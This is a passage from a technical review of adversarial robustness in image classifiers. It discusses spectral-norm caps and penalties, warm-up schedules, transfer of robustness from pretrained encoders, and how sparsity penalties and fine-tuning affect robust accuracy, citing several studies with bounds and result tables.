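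These experiments show that a warm-up can change a baseline's results. If a study gives only the regularised network a warm-up, part of the measured gain, especially in clean accuracy, may come from the warm-up. The experiments do not test a norm regulariser, because every network had the same weight decay throughout.

### Caps that tighten during training

A tight norm limit can prevent a network from learning if it applies from the first step. Bietti and colleagues enforced their spectral cap by clipping the singular values at a threshold after each gradient step. With a fixed threshold, the training loss hardly fell, so they started with a loose threshold and tightened it exponentially to its final value over the first few epochs. They found this important for good results.

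They did not explain the failure, but the cap of 0.8 probably made the gradients too small for the network to learn. Eleven layers with spectral norms of 0.8 can change the scores by at most $0.8^{11}\approx0.086$ times the change in the input. In an untrained network the true factor is much smaller, because the product bound is loose, so all images receive almost the same scores. The gradient for an early layer passes back through the same small factors, so the weights barely move. With a cap of 1.6, the product could be as large as 176, which leaves room for the layers to learn useful directions. After that, a tighter cap removes less of the information that separates the classes.

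This schedule is a warm-up for the regulariser. The final cap stays in force until training ends, so its effect does not have to persist without it.

Gradually strengthening the attack has not worked as well. Wang and colleagues tested *curriculum adversarial training*, which starts with weak attacks and strengthens them when the network stops improving. On CIFAR-10 it raised clean accuracy from 71.03% to 73.02%, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.70% to 34.61%.

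### How an encoder's sensitivity affects a new classifier

When a team reuses an encoder for a new task, it usually discards the old head and trains a new one, so any limit on the old head's weights no longer applies. The robustness of the new classifier depends on how far an attack can move the features and how far they must move to change the prediction.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, stated this as a theorem. Let $g(x)$ be the features and $w_j$ the head's weights for class $j$. The prediction $y$ cannot change under a perturbation $\delta$ if

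$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{(w_y-w_j)^\top g(x)}{\lVert w_y-w_j\rVert_2}$$

The right side is the distance from the features to the nearest boundary between $y$ and another class. Suppose the features are (3, 1) and the two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, and the distance to the boundary is $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The prediction is safe if no allowed attack can move the features farther than that. Rescaling the head does not change this distance.

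A second theorem covers the loss. For cross-entropy, over any fixed set of $n$ images,

$$\text{loss under attack}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\,\max_j\lVert w_j\rVert_2\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\varepsilon}\lVert g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\rVert_2$$

where both losses are averages. Nern and colleagues call the average on the right the *adversarial sensitivity score*. It needs no labels, so a team can compute it before training a head. The bound holds however the encoder was trained, but it can be loose. For an encoder adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and a new head for CIFAR-10, the sensitivity was 0.98 and the largest weight norm 4.4. The bound is then about 8.6, while the measured increase in loss was 0.74. Similarly, the criterion for individual images guaranteed only 13.4% of predictions, although 42.2% survived the attack.

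The bound suggests limiting the norm of the new head. When Nern and colleagues added an ℓ2 penalty to the head in this example, its largest weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. They took this as support for weight regularisation during transfer. But smaller scores can reduce that increase without changing any prediction, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty raised robust accuracy.

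### A spectral penalty on the representation

If the head will be replaced, it makes sense to regularise only the encoder. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, based a penalty on this idea. They measure robustness by the *adversarial distance* $\Delta_x$, the length of the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a correct prediction. If that perturbation changes the class from $c$ to $k$, their lemma gives

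$$\Delta_x\;\ge\;\frac{(w_c-w_k)^\top g(x)}{\lVert w_c-w_k\rVert_2}\cdot\frac{1}{\max_{x'}\lVert J_g(x')\rVert_2}$$

where $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the features and $x'$ ranges over a ball around $x$ that contains the perturbation. The first factor is the same distance to the boundary as before. An input change of length $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ moves the features by at most that length times the largest Jacobian norm, which gives the second factor. In the example, if the Jacobian norm never exceeds 4, no perturbation shorter than $1.41/4\approx0.35$ can change the prediction.

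During pre-training nobody knows the future head, so only the Jacobian norm is available to limit. Computing it over a whole ball would take too much computation. Yang and colleagues replaced it with its layer-by-layer bound and, to simplify the gradients, replaced the product with a sum:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sigma_1(W_l)^2$$

This is Yoshida and Miyato's penalty without the last layer, and it relies on the same loose product bound. The scale argument also applies, since Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a new head could compensate for a uniform rescaling of the features. The penalty can help only if it reduces the strongest directions more than the ones that separate the classes.

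Omitting the head from the penalty made a clear difference in a small network trained to separate four points in a plane. Penalising both layers mainly shrank the head and left the norm of the feature layer large. When the penalty covered only the feature layer, that layer's norm fell, the head's grew, and the decision boundary moved farther from the points. For a ResNet-18 given ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the two versions performed about equally well, and both improved accuracy and robustness compared with no spectral penalty.

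Yang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether the benefit carries over to a new head. In the first, they discarded the head of an MNIST network with one hidden layer and trained a new one on the fixed features. The penalty increased the average adversarial distance without lowering accuracy. In the second, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Barlow Twins, a method that learns without labels by making two altered copies of an image produce similar features. The penalty improved accuracy and robustness only slightly, mostly for the images nearest a decision boundary.

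The transfer experiments better test whether the effect outlasts later training, because the encoder kept changing during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, with the encoder's learning rate set to one fifth of the head's. All versions reached about 96% accuracy. Penalising the encoder during pre-training substantially increased the adversarial distance after fine-tuning, whereas adding a regulariser during fine-tuning typically reduced it. The best combination was the penalty in pre-training and no added regulariser afterwards. On three other datasets (dogs, flowers and indoor scenes), regularised pre-training increased the average distance by roughly 10% and lowered accuracy by up to 2 percentage points.

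The reason for the harm during fine-tuning is unclear. The penalty may change features that the new head needs and that a short fine-tuning run with a small learning rate cannot repair. Batch normalisation may also contribute, since standard residual networks include it and the penalty applies only to the weights.

Yang and colleagues also delayed the penalty during pre-training, switching it on after 80 of 120 epochs on ImageNet and after 900 of 1,000 for Barlow Twins. As with the gradually tightened cap, the network learned useful features before the penalty took effect.

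An increase of 10% is also small compared with the tripling that Finlay and colleagues got on CIFAR-10 from weak adversarial training. The attack used to measure the distances relies only on predicted labels, so vanishing gradients could not affect it, but it may miss the shortest perturbation. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results do not measure any gain on top of adversarial training.

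### Freezing or fine-tuning an adversarially trained encoder

Even the robustness from adversarial pre-training may be lost in later training. Nern and colleagues took two encoders that other teams had trained on ℓ∞ attacks and adapted each to three new tasks. They froze the encoder and trained only the head, fine-tuned the whole network, or trained the head before fine-tuning everything. Each pair of figures in the table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of landscapes and buildings.

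| Pre-training data | New task | Sensitivity before transfer | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Head, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40 | 95 / 36 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
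| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

Fine-tuning the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy by 23 points, but the network lost nearly all the robustness it had gained from adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 42.2% to 3.9%, and the encoder's sensitivity rose from 0.98 to 8.93.

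The ImageNet encoder gave the opposite result on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Its sensitivity was only 1.27 on ImageNet but 15.7 on CIFAR-10, whose images had to be enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side. A head on top of such sensitive features could not be very robust, and fine-tuning improved the features. On Intel Image, where the sensitivity was low, all three methods did about equally well. Freezing therefore preserves an encoder's robustness only on images similar to those it was trained on.

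In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the gain from regularised pre-training seems to have survived fine-tuning better than this. But that gain was much smaller to begin with, and they measured average distances instead of accuracy at a fixed budget. The two results do not show that norm penalties last longer than adversarial training.

### Sparsity penalties before and during transfer

Harm from a regulariser can also carry over to a new task. Barsbey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a penalty that concentrates the weights in a few filters. They then froze the encoder and trained a new linear head on CIFAR-10. Stronger penalties during pre-training made the new classifier less robust. This fits their bound on how concentrated weights raise operator norms and the theorems of Nern and colleagues, because training a new head cannot make a frozen encoder less sensitive.

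The same kind of penalty is harmful when applied only during fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two models pre-trained on ImageNet, a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and a Swin transformer on SVHN. The table gives clean and robust accuracy in percent.

| Penalty strength | Vision transformer, clean | Vision transformer, robust | Swin, clean | Swin, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0 | 38.3 | 88.9 | 38.4 |
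| 0.001 | 92.6 | 36.2 | 87.7 | 36.0 |
| 0.005 | 92.1 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 89.3 | 21.9 | 88.0 | 32.6 |
| 0.05 | 87.3 | 12.3 | 88.1 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 87.5 | 8.3 |

The vision transformer's robust accuracy fell from 38.3% to 11.1%, but part of this fall may reflect its lower clean accuracy. The Swin transformer is clearer evidence. It lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy, so a team that checked only clean accuracy would hardly notice the damage.

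These attacks used a quarter of the usual budget, which is 2/255 for ℓ∞. Barsbey and colleagues do not specify whether this fine-tuning included adversarial examples, so the table does not measure a gain beyond that from adversarial training. They also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on 30,000 captioned photographs. When they tested it on ImageNet without training it on that task, stronger sparsity penalties were again associated with lower robustness.

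Adversarial fine-tuning does not necessarily repair this kind of damage. In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and then fine-tuned it. As they removed more filters, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, even when the fine-tuning used adversarial examples.

Both this work and that of Yang and colleagues found that regularising during fine-tuning was harmful, but the sparsity and spectral penalties have opposite effects on how evenly weight is spread across a layer. The harm from sparsity therefore does not explain why the spectral penalty hurt.

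### Regularised pre-training followed by adversarial training

The most direct test would be to train a network with a norm-based regulariser, remove the regulariser, and then train the network adversarially. The controls would be a network trained on the same schedule without the regulariser and one that skipped the first phase. A brief search found no such experiment.

None of the closest studies combines a norm-regularised pre-training phase with adversarial training afterwards. Farnia and colleagues and Roth and colleagues applied their regularisers during adversarial training, not before it. Wang and colleagues used both phases but no special norm regulariser, and Yang and colleagues followed their regularised phase with ordinary fine-tuning.

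The effects of an early norm limit may not last through a full run of adversarial training. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained entered the adversarial phase with little robustness and gained most of their robustness within a few epochs. If adversarial training can change a network's sensitivity that quickly, it may also erase an advantage from the first phase. Bietti and colleagues found that training with larger PGD budgets raised the product of the spectral norms, so the norms would probably grow again once the limit was removed. An early limit seems more likely to matter if the adversarial phase is short, uses a small learning rate or leaves most of the encoder frozen.

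Four runs of equal length could show whether the regulariser's timing matters, with the regulariser active in neither phase, only the clean phase, only the adversarial phase, or both. Measuring the layer norms and the Jacobian at the switch and at the end would show whether the early limit still held. Each run would need several repeats, because the warm-up alone changed AutoAttack accuracy by −0.02 to +0.87 points in the three CIFAR-10 comparisons of Wang and colleagues.
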